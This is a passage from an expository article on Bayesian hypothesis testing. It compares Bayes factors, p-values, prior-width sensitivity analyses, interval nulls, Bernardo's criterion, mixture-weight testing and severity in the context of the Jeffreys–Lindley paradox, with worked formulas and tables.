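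In their example, the earlier data are worth 100 patients, and the new trial has 50 control patients and 150 treated ones. If the vague part is almost flat, with a variance of 10¹⁰⁰, it gives every result so little probability that it has the greater weight in none of the cases they examine. By their formula, with equal starting weights, the new control patients' average would have to differ from the old one by about 2.6 standard deviations of individual patients' outcomes for the vague part to have the greater weight. If the vague part is instead a unit-information prior centred on the old average, a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations is enough.

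That default has become the common choice in such trials, and Ratta and colleagues identify two problems with it. The first is that the results depend on where the vague part is centred, even though that part is meant to represent a lack of knowledge. The second is that when the new patients differ greatly from the old ones, the trial becomes almost certain to declare a useless treatment effective. This happens because the vague part acts like one extra patient whose outcome equals its centre. It shifts the average of 50 control patients more than the average of 150 treated patients, and if the centre is far enough away, the resulting gap looks like a benefit of the treatment.

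They propose choosing the weight and the variance together. A wide vague part removes both problems as long as the earlier trials start with less weight. Making the vague part ten times as wide requires cutting the prior odds on the earlier data to roughly a tenth. This is Robert's compensation again, and it works well here because the goal is a trial with acceptable error rates. But sponsors and doctors usually set the weight according to how much they trust the earlier trials, and a weight that has to fall whenever the vague part widens no longer measures that trust.

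Elicitation takes time, experts disagree, and someone has to decide which earlier studies are relevant. If journals publish mainly large effects, a prior based on published studies will also be too wide. An analyst who wants a particular answer can select studies that give a convenient width, which makes it harder for readers to see that the width was chosen.

### What a convention is good for

Lovric objects to defaults because a published scale may fall on either side of the flip point. In his example with 50 observations and z = 2, the packages' default Cauchy scale falls almost exactly on it. A scale of 0.6 would have given a BF01 of 0.9, which slightly favors the alternative, and a scale of 1 would have given 1.3, which slightly favors the null. No rule can avoid this, because every result with z above 1 has a flip point.

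The example is less damaging than it looks, because a BF01 of 1 means the data favor neither hypothesis, and any prior will give that value for some results. With 100 observations, the default prior gives it at z = 2.14 (p ≈ 0.032). The objection has more force against a researcher who reports a BF01 of 0.9 as evidence for an effect, or 1.3 as evidence against one, when a slightly different convention would have reversed the conclusion.

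Defenders of conventions can reply that an analyst who is free to choose any width can do far more damage. With z = 2.5, such an analyst can report anything between odds of 5.5 to 1 for the alternative and overwhelming odds for the null. A published scale at least stops the analyst from choosing a width to suit the result, but there are now many published rules. The table applies them to 100 observations, with z = 2.5 and with a weaker result of z = 2.1 (p = 0.036).

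| Rule | BF01 at z = 2.5 | BF01 at z = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of three standard errors | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Uniform in the logarithm, 0.1σ to 10σ | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| BIC | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| Cauchy, scale 0.707σ | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| Fractional, b = 1/n | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Unit-information | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| Cauchy, scale σ | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Intrinsic, arithmetic | 0.63 | 1.6 |

At z = 2.5, all the rules favour the alternative, though none by much more than 5 to 1. At z = 2.1, an analyst who picks a rule after seeing the result can report odds of 2.3 to 1 for the alternative or 1.6 to 1 for the null, and can cite a respectable source for either. A convention prevents this only if the analyst, or the whole field, has settled on one rule beforehand.

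An elicited prior that the analyst registers before the data come in gives the same protection as a default, and unlike a default it expresses the analyst's claim about the effect. Without a dated record, a reader cannot tell whether a scale of 0.61 came from a theory or from trying several values, whereas a scale of 0.707 raises no such suspicion in a field where everyone uses it.

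## Reporting the result over many widths

An analyst can also report the Bayes factor for a range of widths, so that readers can look up the result for the width they find reasonable. The statistician J. M. Dickey proposed this in 1973. The approach is appealing partly because the Bayes factor has a fixed limit on one side, whatever the width, and anyone can calculate that limit from z alone.

### The most a prior can do for the alternative

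In 1963 the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage worked out how far any prior could push the Bayes factor against a point null. The alternative's marginal likelihood is an average of likelihoods, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. For a normal mean, the largest likelihood belongs to the value that matches the estimate exactly, and the null's likelihood is e^(−z²/2) times as high. Therefore, whatever the prior,

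$$\mathrm{BF01}\ \ge\ e^{-z^2/2}$$

The bound is 0.15 for z = 1.96 and 0.044 for z = 2.5. Only a prior with all its mass on the estimate reaches it.

Edwards, Lindman and Savage also found the limit for normal priors centred on the null value. If z is greater than 1 in either direction, BF01 is lowest where τ²/s² = z² − 1, and substituting this width into the formula for a normal mean gives

$$\mathrm{BF01}\ \ge\ |z|\,e^{-(z^2-1)/2}$$

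The second bound is 0.47 for z = 1.96 and 0.18 for z = 2.5. It is 1.65|z| times the first bound, so it is about four times as high at z = 2.5. If |z| is 1 or less, the bound for these priors is 1.

### The comparison with p-values

*Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) compares such bounds with p-values for four classes of prior. The table gives the lowest posterior probability of the null that each class allows at even prior odds. The row for z = 2.5 is calculated from the paper's formulas.

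| z | p-value | Any prior | Symmetric about the null | Symmetric, never rising away from the null | Normal, centred on the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 0.10 | 20.5% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 41.2% |
| 1.96 | 0.05 | 12.8% | 22.7% | 29.0% | 32.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.012 | 4.2% | 8.1% | 12.7% | 15.3% |
| 2.576 | 0.01 | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| 3.291 | 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

The fifth column excludes priors that single out particular non-zero effects. With the remaining priors, the null's posterior probability is at least 29% when p is 0.05. Berger and Sellke noticed that the smallest Bayes factor in that class is close to the p-value of a result one standard error nearer the null. For example, the smallest Bayes factor at z = 2.5 is 0.146, and the p-value at z = 1.5 is 0.134. They suggested treating a result two standard errors from the null as mild evidence against it, and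 a result three standard errors away as significant.

None of this needs a large sample, so this objection to p-values is separate from the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Berger and Sellke illustrate it with an imaginary astronomer who looks back over many tests in which half the nulls were true and picks out the results between 1.96 and 2 standard errors from the null. A true null produces such a result 0.44% of the time and a false one at most 1.6% of the time, so at least 22% of the selected nulls must be true.

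*P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016), a blog post defending significance tests, cites an objection by the statisticians George Casella and Roger Berger, who blamed the gap on the high prior probability given to the null, not on the p-value. The percentages do depend on that prior probability. At z = 1.96, the null's probability falls to 5% if it starts at 15% and the alternative gets the symmetric prior that most favors it. Berger and Sellke doubted that a test starting with such a low probability for the null would convince anyone. The objection does not affect the bounds on the Bayes factor, which do not involve the prior odds. A critic could object more fundamentally that no exact value should have a positive prior probability. Berger and Sellke's partial answer is that, for symmetric priors, the bound stays the same if the null is a small interval and the estimate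 lies at least one standard error outside it.

### Why only one side has a limit

The prior affects only the alternative's average likelihood, which can be arbitrarily close to zero but cannot exceed the likelihood of the best-fitting value. Cousins makes the related point that the ratio of the null's likelihood to the best-fitting value's likelihood does not depend on the prior width or the sample size.

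At z = 2.5, a proponent who is free to pick any prior can therefore claim at most 23 to 1 for the alternative, or 5.5 to 1 with a normal prior centred on the null. A critic who wants 1,000 to 1 for the null can get it by choosing a prior width of about 23,000 standard errors. Readers can check a Bayes factor that favours the alternative against the bound even if the article doesn't give the prior, but they can learn little from a Bayes factor of 44 in favour of the null until they know the width.

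The lower bound is also a poor substitute for the Bayes factor. If it is high, the data cannot be strong evidence against the null, but if it is low, the actual Bayes factor may still be high. The bound does not depend on sample size, so with 1,000 observations and p = 0.05 the unit-information prior gives the null a posterior probability of 82%, far above the 29% in the table. Berger and Sellke add that the bound for unrestricted priors becomes nearly useless when a test involves many parameters. With ten of them, a result at p = 0.05 gives a bound of about 1 in 9,400, because all ten can be adjusted at once to fit the data. An upper bound would be more useful to someone hoping to reject the null, but it requires judging which priors are too wide to consider. This is why Berger and Sellke recommended showing the Bayes factor over many priors, for instance as a contour graph with the mean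 of a normal prior on one axis and its variance on the other.

### Reading a sensitivity curve

A sensitivity curve plots the Bayes factor, usually on a logarithmic scale, against the prior width. For a prior centred on the null and a z above 1, the curve for BF01 starts at 1, falls, and then rises through 1 again at the flip point.

For the earlier example of 100 measurements with z = 2.5, normal priors give a BF01 below 1/3 at widths from about 0.09σ to 0.71σ. BF01 then rises to 1 at the flip point, 2.26σ, and to 3 at 6.8σ. A reader who expects typical effects of around half a standard deviation can see that the data favor the alternative by more than 3 to 1. Readers can also see how large an effect they would have to expect for the data to favor the null.

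Some curves of the Bayes factor against prior width never cross 1. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) plots one for an experiment on whether smiling makes things seem funnier. The 53 participants made to smile gave slightly lower ratings than the 57 made to pout, and the data favour the null at every width plotted, so arguing about the width would be pointless.

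### Bayes factor functions

Johnson, Pramanik and Shudde (2023), in *Bayes factor functions for reporting outcomes of hypothesis tests*, put effect size on the horizontal axis in place of prior width. For each effect size ω, measured in standard deviations, they use a prior with two peaks, at ω and −ω, and a density of zero at the null value. With g = nω²/2, the Bayes factor for a normal mean is

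$$\mathrm{BF10}=(1+g)^{-3/2}\left[1+\frac{g z^2}{1+g}\right]\exp\!\left[\frac{g z^2}{2(1+g)}\right]$$

For z = 2 and 100 observations, the curve peaks at an effect size of 0.15, where the data favour the alternative by 2.9 to 1. Past 0.4 they favour the null, and past 0.8 they do so by more than 5 to 1.

Their best example concerns 707 patients with stomach cancer and a possible link between blood type and the site of the tumour. The p-value is 0.049. Three earlier analyses used different methods, and each reported a single Bayes factor of about 3 in favour of a link. The new curve also peaks at about 3, but at an effect size of 0.035. Above 0.068, it favours the absence of a link, and for an effect of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, the odds against a link are more than 400 to 1. The three single figures didn't show that the data support only a minute effect.

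The curves also make it easy to combine studies of the same effect, by multiplying their Bayes factors at each effect size. Johnson and colleagues did this for a psychology experiment with 85 students (p = 0.021) and its replication with 140 (p = 0.141). The combined curve peaks at an effect size of 0.14, where the Bayes factor is 5.75 to 1 in favor of an effect, and shows no support for sizes above 0.31.

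Quoting only the peak would repeat the selection that Jeffreys wanted to correct for, because the data determine where the peak falls. Johnson and colleagues therefore describe the 5.75 as the most evidence against the null that the data could provide within their family of priors.

### Curves without refitting

For a normal mean, the whole curve comes from one formula. In more complicated models, a computer has to draw thousands of samples from the posterior distribution, and each new prior normally needs a new run. If one run takes a day, a curve with 30 points takes a month. Two methods published in 2026 avoid most of this work.

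Bartoš and colleagues treat the prior width as one more unknown. They give it a uniform distribution over the range to be plotted and fit this enlarged model once. Because every width started out equally probable, the posterior density at each width is proportional to the marginal likelihood at that width. An ordinary calculation at one reference width w₀ then fixes the height of the whole curve:

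$$\mathrm{BF10}(w)=\mathrm{BF10}(w_0)\times\frac{p(w\mid D)}{p(w_0\mid D)}$$

The difficult step is estimating the density from the samples. The width affects only the prior, so the likelihood cancels and the recommended estimator needs only ratios of prior densities. In the smiling experiment, where exact answers are available, it was within 1–2% of them, while ordinary smoothing of the samples was off by as much as 10–20% at the edges. The recommended estimator was also accurate with only 3,000 samples. When the researchers varied the prior's mean as well as its width, they had to leave one corner of the plot blank because too few samples fell there.

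They also reanalysed nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem that claimed to find precognition. Refitting at ten widths took about 13 minutes, and the new method took less than a minute. The Bayes factor for an effect exceeds 100 at almost every width, so by this test the conclusion is extremely robust. But when Bartoš and colleagues averaged over 36 models, most of which allow for publication bias, the Bayes factor was close to 1 or below it across the whole range. The first analysis gave a stable result because it varied only the prior, while the problem was in its model of how the results came to be published.

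In *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, Hu and McEwen (2026) reuse samples from an already fitted model. They weight each sample by the new prior's density divided by the old one's, resample in proportion to those weights, and compute the new marginal likelihood from the resampled set. This works only if the old samples cover the region where the new posterior lies, so the method includes a diagnostic to detect when a full refit is necessary.

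They tested the method on a ten-parameter normal problem and a two-parameter problem with a curved likelihood. It failed once in the first, when the prior was narrower than the likelihood, and once in the second, when the prior was centred far from the data. The diagnostic detected both failures. Their main test was on the strength of primordial gravitational waves, which cosmologists express as a ratio r. Switching from a prior uniform in the logarithm of r to one uniform in r from 0 to 1 lowered the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 15. Full refits by two different methods gave factors of about 17 and 20, which agree with the first figure within the margins of error. The calculation took about ten minutes on one processor core, while a refit took more than 1,000 core-hours, roughly 6,000 times as much processor time.

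### Who chooses the range

The analyst still has to choose which widths to plot, and a verbal summary can depend heavily on that choice. For the 100 measurements with z = 2.5, a plot from 0.1σ to 2σ shows the data favouring the alternative throughout, and the analyst can call the result robust. If the plot extends to 10σ, the data favour the null by 4.4 to 1 at the widest point.

The curve is less vulnerable than the summary to the choice of widths. For normal priors wider than about ten standard errors, BF01 grows almost in proportion to the width, so readers can extend the curve as far as they like. Averaging the curve into one number would still require choosing weights for the widths, and the result would be the Bayes factor for another prior. If the weights are even from zero up to some maximum, raising the maximum moves the result towards the null without limit, which is Bartlett's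 paradox again.

Someone also has to choose the family of priors, as *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) acknowledges. Berger and Sellke expected the shape to matter little, but they had in mind replacing a normal prior with a Cauchy. The density of Johnson and colleagues' two-peaked priors near the null falls with the cube of the width, so a tenfold widening eventually multiplies BF01 by 1,000 instead of 10. On the same 100 measurements, these priors start to favour the null at a standard deviation of about 0.89σ, compared with 2.26σ for normal priors. A curve reported without its prior family is therefore almost as hard to interpret as a single Bayes factor reported without its width.

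Bartoš and colleagues advise plotting a plausible set of priors, leaving out effects in the wrong direction if the hypothesis predicts a direction, and not going far beyond the widths that the data support. The last limit is partly computational, because their estimates become unreliable where there are few samples. If it excludes a width that a critic wants to discuss, an ordinary refit at that width is worth the extra computation.

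They suggest that statisticians on a clinical trial could use a curve to show that only a highly implausible prior would overturn the result. The same argument applies to the 100 measurements. With normal priors, the data favour the null only at widths above 2.26σ, and Johnson and colleagues note that effects larger than 1σ are uncommon in the social and behavioural sciences. A critic in those fields who prefers the null on these data would have to defend a prior that gives about two-thirds of its probability to effects larger than 1σ.

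## The view that the test itself should be replaced

A curve over many widths still leaves readers to choose a width, and some statisticians conclude that the test itself is flawed. In his article on the reversal paradox, Lovric points out that p-values do not have this problem, because all frequentists calculate the same p-value from the same data. Some critics of the test would keep the Bayes factor but use it to test whether an effect is negligible instead of exactly zero, while others would give up the Bayes factor.

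### An interval in place of a point

In *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, Lovric blames the paradox on placing a lump of prior probability on a single value. No finite data set, he argues, can tell whether a quantity equals that value exactly. He would replace the point null with an interval null, which says that θ lies within a distance δ of θ₀, where δ is the smallest effect that matters scientifically. Both hypotheses then have a parameter prior, π₀ inside the interval and π₁ outside it, and the Bayes factor is

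$$\mathrm{BF01}=\frac{\int_{|\theta-\theta_0|\le\delta}P(D\mid\theta)\,\pi_0(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_{|\theta-\theta_0|>\delta}P(D\mid\theta)\,\pi_1(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

If z stays at 1.96 while the sample grows, the estimate moves towards θ₀ and eventually falls well inside the interval. Every value the alternative allows is then many standard errors from the estimate. Lovric shows that the denominator of the Bayes factor shrinks exponentially with n, while the numerator shrinks only as 1/√n. The Bayes factor therefore moves towards the null even faster than in a test of a point null.

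The conflict ends because the frequentist also changes tests, and with enough data both methods support the conclusion that the effect is negligible. An equivalence test assumes that the effect is larger than δ in one direction or the other, and concludes that it is negligible only if the data reject both possibilities. With δ = 0.1σ and z = 1.96, an equivalence test at the 5% level reaches this conclusion once there are 1,300 observations. By 10,000 observations, the Bayes factor for the interval null exceeds 10¹⁶ if both priors are uniform and the alternative allows effects up to 1σ.

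However, it can take a large sample for the equivalence test and the Bayes factor to agree. With 400 observations and the same z, the equivalence test is inconclusive. The Bayes factor already favours the interval null, by 9.6 to 1 if the alternative allows effects up to 1σ and by 106 to 1 if it allows effects up to 10σ.

### Statistical and practical significance

Priyantha Wijayatunga argues in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that the paradox comes from confusing statistical with practical significance. Because a significance test measures distance in standard errors, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant if the sample is large enough. In his view, people who state a sharp value usually mean a small range around it.

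Wijayatunga takes his example from an article by the philosopher Jan Sprenger, who used it to discuss tests of extrasensory perception. It has 104,490,000 trials, each with a 50% chance of success if the null is true. There were 52,263,471 successes, a rate of 0.5001768, which is 3.6 standard errors above one half and has a p-value of about 0.0003. With a uniform prior on the success rate, the Bayes factor favours the null by about 12 to 1. Wijayatunga proposes treating any rate from 0.4995 to 0.5005 as equivalent to one half. The 99% confidence interval, 0.50005 to 0.50030, lies entirely inside that range, so he accepts the null and would let the researcher override the p-value.

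The z value can stay fixed as the sample grows without limit only if the null is true, so he regards the rejection as one of the false alarms that a significance test permits. But a researcher with one large sample still cannot tell whether the rejection is a false alarm.

His rule for accepting the null is also too lenient, because it requires only that the confidence interval overlap the range of negligible effects. In the earlier example, 100 measurements had an average of 0.25σ and a standard error of 0.1σ. Suppose that effects up to 0.1σ are negligible. The 95% interval runs from about 0.05σ to 0.45σ and overlaps the negligible range, so the rule accepts the null, although the estimate is two and a half times the largest negligible effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms to statistical practice, describes a more cautious measure, the second-generation p-value,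 which is the fraction of the interval estimate that lies in the negligible range, corrected towards one half when the interval is too wide to be informative. Here it is about 0.12, so most of the interval lies outside the range.

Practical significance is also the wrong standard for some questions. If people could shift a random device by 0.018 percentage points by thought alone, the effect would be astonishing even though it had no practical use. A better reason for allowing a range around zero in such an experiment is that a small fault in the apparatus could produce the same shift. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* warns that evidence for an exact zero does not establish practical equivalence, or vice versa.

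### A null concentrated near zero

Wagenmakers and Ly dispute the common belief that the paradox depends on an exact null. They replace the point null with a "peri-null", a narrow normal prior centred on the null value, and keep a wider normal prior for the alternative. Write τ₀ for the narrow width and τ₁ for the wide one. The marginal likelihood of each hypothesis is the height of a normal curve with variance τ² + s², so their ratio is

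$$\mathrm{BF01}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau_1^2+s^2}{\tau_0^2+s^2}}\;\exp\!\left[-\frac{z^2}{2}\left(\frac{s^2}{\tau_0^2+s^2}-\frac{s^2}{\tau_1^2+s^2}\right)\right]$$

As the sample grows at a fixed z, s goes to zero, the exponential goes to 1, and the Bayes factor goes to τ₁/τ₀. Support for the null now has a limit, but that limit is always above 1, so data with any fixed p-value favour the peri-null once the sample is large enough. The table keeps z at 1.96 and gives the peri-null a width of 0.1σ.

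| n | Point null, τ₁ = σ | Peri-null, τ₁ = σ | Peri-null, τ₁ = 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 98 |
| 1,000,000 | 146 | 10.0 | 100 |

At 100 observations, the peri-null does better than the point null because it gives some probability to small effects like the one observed. As observations increase, its advantage over the alternative levels off at 10 to 1, or at 100 to 1 if the alternative is ten times as wide. Bartlett's paradox therefore remains in full, because widening the alternative still favors the peri-null.

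This result refutes the claim that the conflict requires an exact null, but not Lovric's position. Wagenmakers and Ly compare the peri-null with a p-value for an effect of exactly zero, and someone who holds the peri-null does not believe that the effect is exactly zero. Lovric would replace that p-value too. The dispute is therefore partly about which significance test should be compared with the Bayes factor.

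Exact nulls also have a positive defence, which Wagenmakers and Ly trace to the philosopher C. D. Broad. In 1918 Broad considered a population of n things and assumed that the number with some property was equally likely to be anything from 0 to n. If all m things in a sample have the property, the probability that the whole population has it is (m + 1)/(n + 1). For a sample of 1,000 from a population of a million, that is only 0.1%. Jeffreys called the result preposterous, since it meant we could never be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples. He and Dorothy Wrinch concluded that a general law needs its own share of prior probability.

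A supporter of interval nulls can reply that, on Broad's assumption, the same 1,000 successes give a probability of more than 99.99% that at least 99% of the population has the property. Someone who needs only a reliable rule can therefore do without the lump of prior probability, but anyone who thinks the law may hold without exception, as physicists think some laws do, still needs it.

### The width stays in the integral

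Lovric considers δ easier to justify than a prior width because it has a direct scientific meaning. But the interval null adds δ to the choices without removing the width, because π₁ remains in the denominator of his Bayes factor. Let π₀ be uniform within δ of the null value and let π₁ be uniform from there out to a largest effect L on either side. Their heights are 1/(2δ) and 1/(2(L − δ)). Write A for the fraction of the area under the likelihood curve that lies inside the interval. If L is well beyond the estimate, the integrals give

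$$\mathrm{BF01}=\frac{L-\delta}{\delta}\times\frac{A}{1-A}$$

The data determine A once δ is fixed, but they do not affect L. The Bayes factor therefore grows without limit as L increases. The table shows this for the 100 measurements with z = 2.5, again taking 0.1σ as the largest negligible effect, so A is 0.067.

| Largest effect allowed, L | BF01, point null | BF01, interval null |
|---|---|---|
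| 1σ | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 2σ | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 10σ | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 100σ | 35 | 71 |

The flip point for the interval null is 1.5σ. The interval null does about twice as well as the point null here because the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors outside the interval.

The posterior probability does not depend on the width if a single uniform prior covers the whole range from −L to L. The prior odds on the interval null are then δ/(L − δ), which cancels the first factor in the formula. The null's posterior probability is 6.7% for every L in the table. But its prior probability falls from 10% when L is 1σ to 0.1% when L is 100σ, which is unacceptable to anyone who thinks a negligible effect is a serious possibility.

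An interval null helps someone who must choose between a sharp hypothesis and a vague one when the sharp hypothesis means "close to this value". It stops a tiny departure from counting against the sharp hypothesis in a large sample, but it doesn't determine how heavily to penalise the vague hypothesis for allowing large effects.

### Bernardo's reference criterion

The Spanish statistician José-Miguel Bernardo rejected both the lump of probability and the Bayes factor. In a passage quoted by Wagenmakers and Ly, he objects that a lump of fixed size makes the test wrongly accept the null whenever the true value differs from it by something on the order of 1/√n. This happens in the earlier example, where the true mean is 0.05σ from the null and 400 observations typically favour the null by 12 to 1.

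Bernardo treats the test as a decision about whether it is safe to go on using the null value. His method begins with a reference prior, which is designed to let the data dominate. For a normal mean it is flat, which is harmless here because the method uses it only for estimation. The next step is to measure how badly the null value would predict a repeat of the experiment if the true value were θ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a normal mean is (θ − θ₀)²/(2s²). Averaging this over the posterior distribution of θ gives

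$$\text{expected loss}=\frac{1+z^2}{2}$$

At z = 2.5 the expected loss, which is an average log-likelihood ratio, is 3.6. This corresponds to odds of about 38 to 1 against the null value. The researcher rejects the null if the loss exceeds a chosen threshold. Both paradoxes disappear because the formula has no prior width and no separate term for sample size.

They disappear because the criterion, like the p-value, depends only on z. It therefore sets the kind of fixed threshold that Jeffreys objected to. In the extrasensory perception data the loss is 7.0, or about 1,100 to 1 against chance, whereas the Bayes factor was 12 to 1 in favour of chance. The loss also never falls below 0.5, so no data can build up support for the null.

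The size of the loss also depends on what one wants to predict. If the goal is to predict one more trial instead of another 104,490,000, the expected loss from using one half is about 0.00000007. A researcher can therefore keep one half when betting on the next trial, but should abandon it when planning to repeat the whole experiment.

Sprenger recommended a score of this form in 2013. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert finds the divergence a natural measure but notes that the theory does not supply the threshold. He is also interested in other scoring rules that do not depend on the arbitrary constant in an improper prior, including one that Aapo Hyvärinen proposed in 2005. For a normal mean with a flat prior, Hyvärinen's rule applied to the whole sample selects the null whenever z is between −1.41 and 1.41. Robert describes such scores as a consistent way to select models, but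 in this case, when the null is true, the rule selects the alternative in about 16% of samples, however large they are.

Bernardo's criterion suits someone deciding whether a sharp value is accurate enough for a particular use, but a theory gets no credit under it for making a risky prediction. If a theory predicted an exact value and the estimate matched it, the loss is 0.5 however wide a range of values the rival theory allowed.

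### Estimation and predictive checks

The American statistician Andrew Gelman prefers to estimate the size of an effect and check how well the fitted model reproduces the data. Lovric quotes a 2013 article in which Gelman and Cosma Shalizi call the paradox "a problem without a solution". Researchers who take their approach do not need a solution. For the 100 measurements, they would report an effect of 0.25σ, with a 95% interval from about 0.05σ to 0.45σ. Widening an already wide prior would hardly change these numbers.

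A posterior predictive check tests whether the model behind such an estimate fits the data. The researcher draws parameter values from the posterior distribution, simulates a new data set from each, and checks whether some feature of the real data is unusual among the simulated ones. If the feature is the average, only 1.2% of data sets simulated from the point null have an average at least as far from zero as the real one. This percentage is the ordinary p-value, because the null has no parameter to estimate. Under the vague alternative, the simulated averages centre on the observed average, so the data look typical.

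The vague alternative would pass this check whatever the observed average, since the researcher fits it to the data before simulating. Simulating from its prior instead would not penalise it either. If the prior is 1,000 standard errors wide, an average 2.5 standard errors from its centre is unremarkable. These checks can expose a hypothesis that fits badly, but they do not penalise a hypothesis for giving probability to results that did not occur.

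Estimation works best when the sharp hypothesis is one value of a quantity that could plausibly take many others. The researcher can then use the estimate instead of choosing between hypotheses. Estimation helps less with the earlier question of whether one compiler copied another's table of sines, because the user of the table wants to know which of two things happened.

### A mixture weight in place of the Bayes factor

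Christian Robert, whose defence of the penalty appeared earlier, now favours a different method. In *The expected demise of the Bayes factor*, Robert (2015) gives several reasons for moving away from Bayes factors. The prior enters twice, through the odds between hypotheses and through the parameter priors. The result also has no natural scale for deciding how much evidence is enough, and a single number does not show its own uncertainty.

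The alternative comes from Kamary, Mengersen and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian hypothesis testing as a mixture estimation model*, with Robert among them. They act as if each observation came from one model with probability w and from the other with probability 1 − w:

$$x\sim w\,f_1(x\mid\theta_1)+(1-w)\,f_2(x\mid\theta_2)$$

Each model is a special case of the mixture, with weight w = 1 or w = 0. The researcher puts a prior on w and estimates it, and its posterior distribution replaces the Bayes factor. Kamary and colleagues suggest a Beta prior with both parameters at 0.5, which has its highest density near 0 and 1. They prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the value of w for the correct model as the sample grows. If one model is a special case of the other, the proof requires the Beta parameter on the larger model's side to be smaller than the number of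 extra parameters in that model. Testing a mean adds one parameter, so 0.5 meets this condition.

The method can also show that neither model is satisfactory. Kamary and colleagues simulated 100 data sets from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7 and compared two wrong models, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a double-exponential distribution. In most cases the weight did not approach 0 or 1, even with 1,000 observations. By contrast, the posterior probability of the normal model varied over the whole range from 0 to 1 across data sets, so a reader who saw only one analysis could easily have mistaken the result for firm support for one of the models.

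In a second example, they compared two standard regression models, the logistic and the probit, on the relation between body mass and diabetes in 200 Pima women. The estimated weight of the logistic model was between 0.35 and 0.46, so the data did not distinguish them. They then simulated 10,000 observations from a known logistic model. The estimated weight was 0.998 with a Beta parameter of 0.1 but only 0.84 with the recommended 0.5. The choice of this prior matters less as the sample grows, but for two models this similar it still mattered at 10,000 observations.

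The smallest effect that a Bayes factor can reliably detect shrinks as √(ln n)/√n, where n is the sample size. Kamary and colleagues show that the mixture method can achieve 1/√n. The extra √(ln n) arises because the threshold in Jeffreys's tests rises with n. The mixture method can therefore detect smaller effects, but it gives up the stricter standard of evidence that Jeffreys thought should apply to large samples.

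The method does not solve Bartlett's paradox for a point null. Kamary and colleagues allow improper priors only on parameters that have the same meaning in both models, which they describe as a partial removal of the ban. The mean under test belongs only to the alternative, so its prior needs a definite width τ. When τ is very large, any assignment of the observations to the two models that gives at least one to the alternative has a marginal likelihood that falls roughly as 1/τ. Only assigning every observation to the null avoids this penalty. As τ goes to infinity, the posterior for the null's weight therefore tends to a Beta(n + ½, ½) distribution, whatever the data. With 100 observations, its mean is 0.995.

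The weight and the Bayes factor also measure different things. Kamary and colleagues interpret the weight as the proportion of the data that supports a model. This makes sense for a drug trial, where only some patients may respond, but not for theories of gravity, which are meant to apply to every observation of Mercury.

The difference is largest when there is only one result. In the numbered-cells example, a result in cell 43 favoured the five-cell hypothesis A over the 100-cell hypothesis B by 20 to 1, which raises A's probability from 50% to 95% at even prior odds. In the mixture method, the same result raises A's expected weight from 0.50 to only 0.73, because one observation says little about a proportion. If B covers 1,000 cells, the weight is 0.75, and adding more cells to B raises it no further. The mixture method therefore largely protects a person who must choose after one result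 from an opponent who adds cells to the vague hypothesis, but it also gives that person little credit for a sharp prediction that came true.

### Severity

The econometrician Aris Spanos defends significance tests and adds a step that he developed with the philosopher Deborah Mayo. They say a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well had it been false. After a test rejects the null, the researcher uses this idea to assess claims about the size of the effect. For a normal mean θ, the severity of the claim that θ is greater than θ₁ is the probability, if θ equals θ₁, of an estimate no larger than the observed one.

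For the 100 measurements, the claim that the mean is above zero has a severity of 99.4%, which falls to 93% for the claim that it is above 0.1σ, 69% for 0.2σ and 31% for 0.3σ. If the researcher requires a severity of at least 90%, the data warrant the claim that the mean is above about 0.12σ.

This gives a frequentist answer to the growing-sample paradox. If z is 1.96, the mean that the data warrant at 90% severity is 0.068σ with 100 observations, 0.0068σ with 10,000 and 0.00068σ with a million. The same p-value thus supports a smaller effect as the sample grows. Spanos accuses naive users of p-values of a "fallacy of rejection", treating evidence against the null as evidence for a particular alternative, and Bayesians of a "fallacy of acceptance", treating a lack of evidence against the null as evidence for it. In his example, the null value of a success rate is 0.2, and the p-value is 0.0027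 while the Bayes factor favours the null by about 8 to 1. He points out that the data support other values better than 0.2.

In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert replies with a version of Jeffreys's argument about selection. The better-fitting values come from the data and would change if someone repeated the experiment, whereas 0.2 came from a theory before the experiment. This is a good answer to the charge that the Bayes factor overlooks better-supported values, but it does not show that 0.2 is close enough to the truth for a given purpose, which severity is meant to help judge.

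Robert's main objection is that severity requires the researcher to make two further decisions, choosing a threshold such as 90% and then judging whether the effect that passes it is large enough to matter. In Spanos's example, the effect that passes at 90% is a success rate above about 0.2009, and no calculation can settle whether a difference of 0.0009 is important. Robert argues that the researcher is relying on an unstated loss function and would do better to state it. He also objects that Spanos begins with a two-sided test and then uses the data to choose which direction to examine.

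Reporting severity for a range of effects, as above, removes the need for a threshold. Any method that distinguishes large effects from small ones, including Lovric's interval null, requires a judgement about importance. But Robert also remarks that the most natural reading of a severity curve is Bayesian. The case of a normal mean supports him, because the severity of the claim that θ exceeds θ₁ equals its posterior probability under a flat prior. Severity therefore adds little to a report of the estimate and its standard error, though it may discourage readers from treating a small p-value as proof of a large effect.

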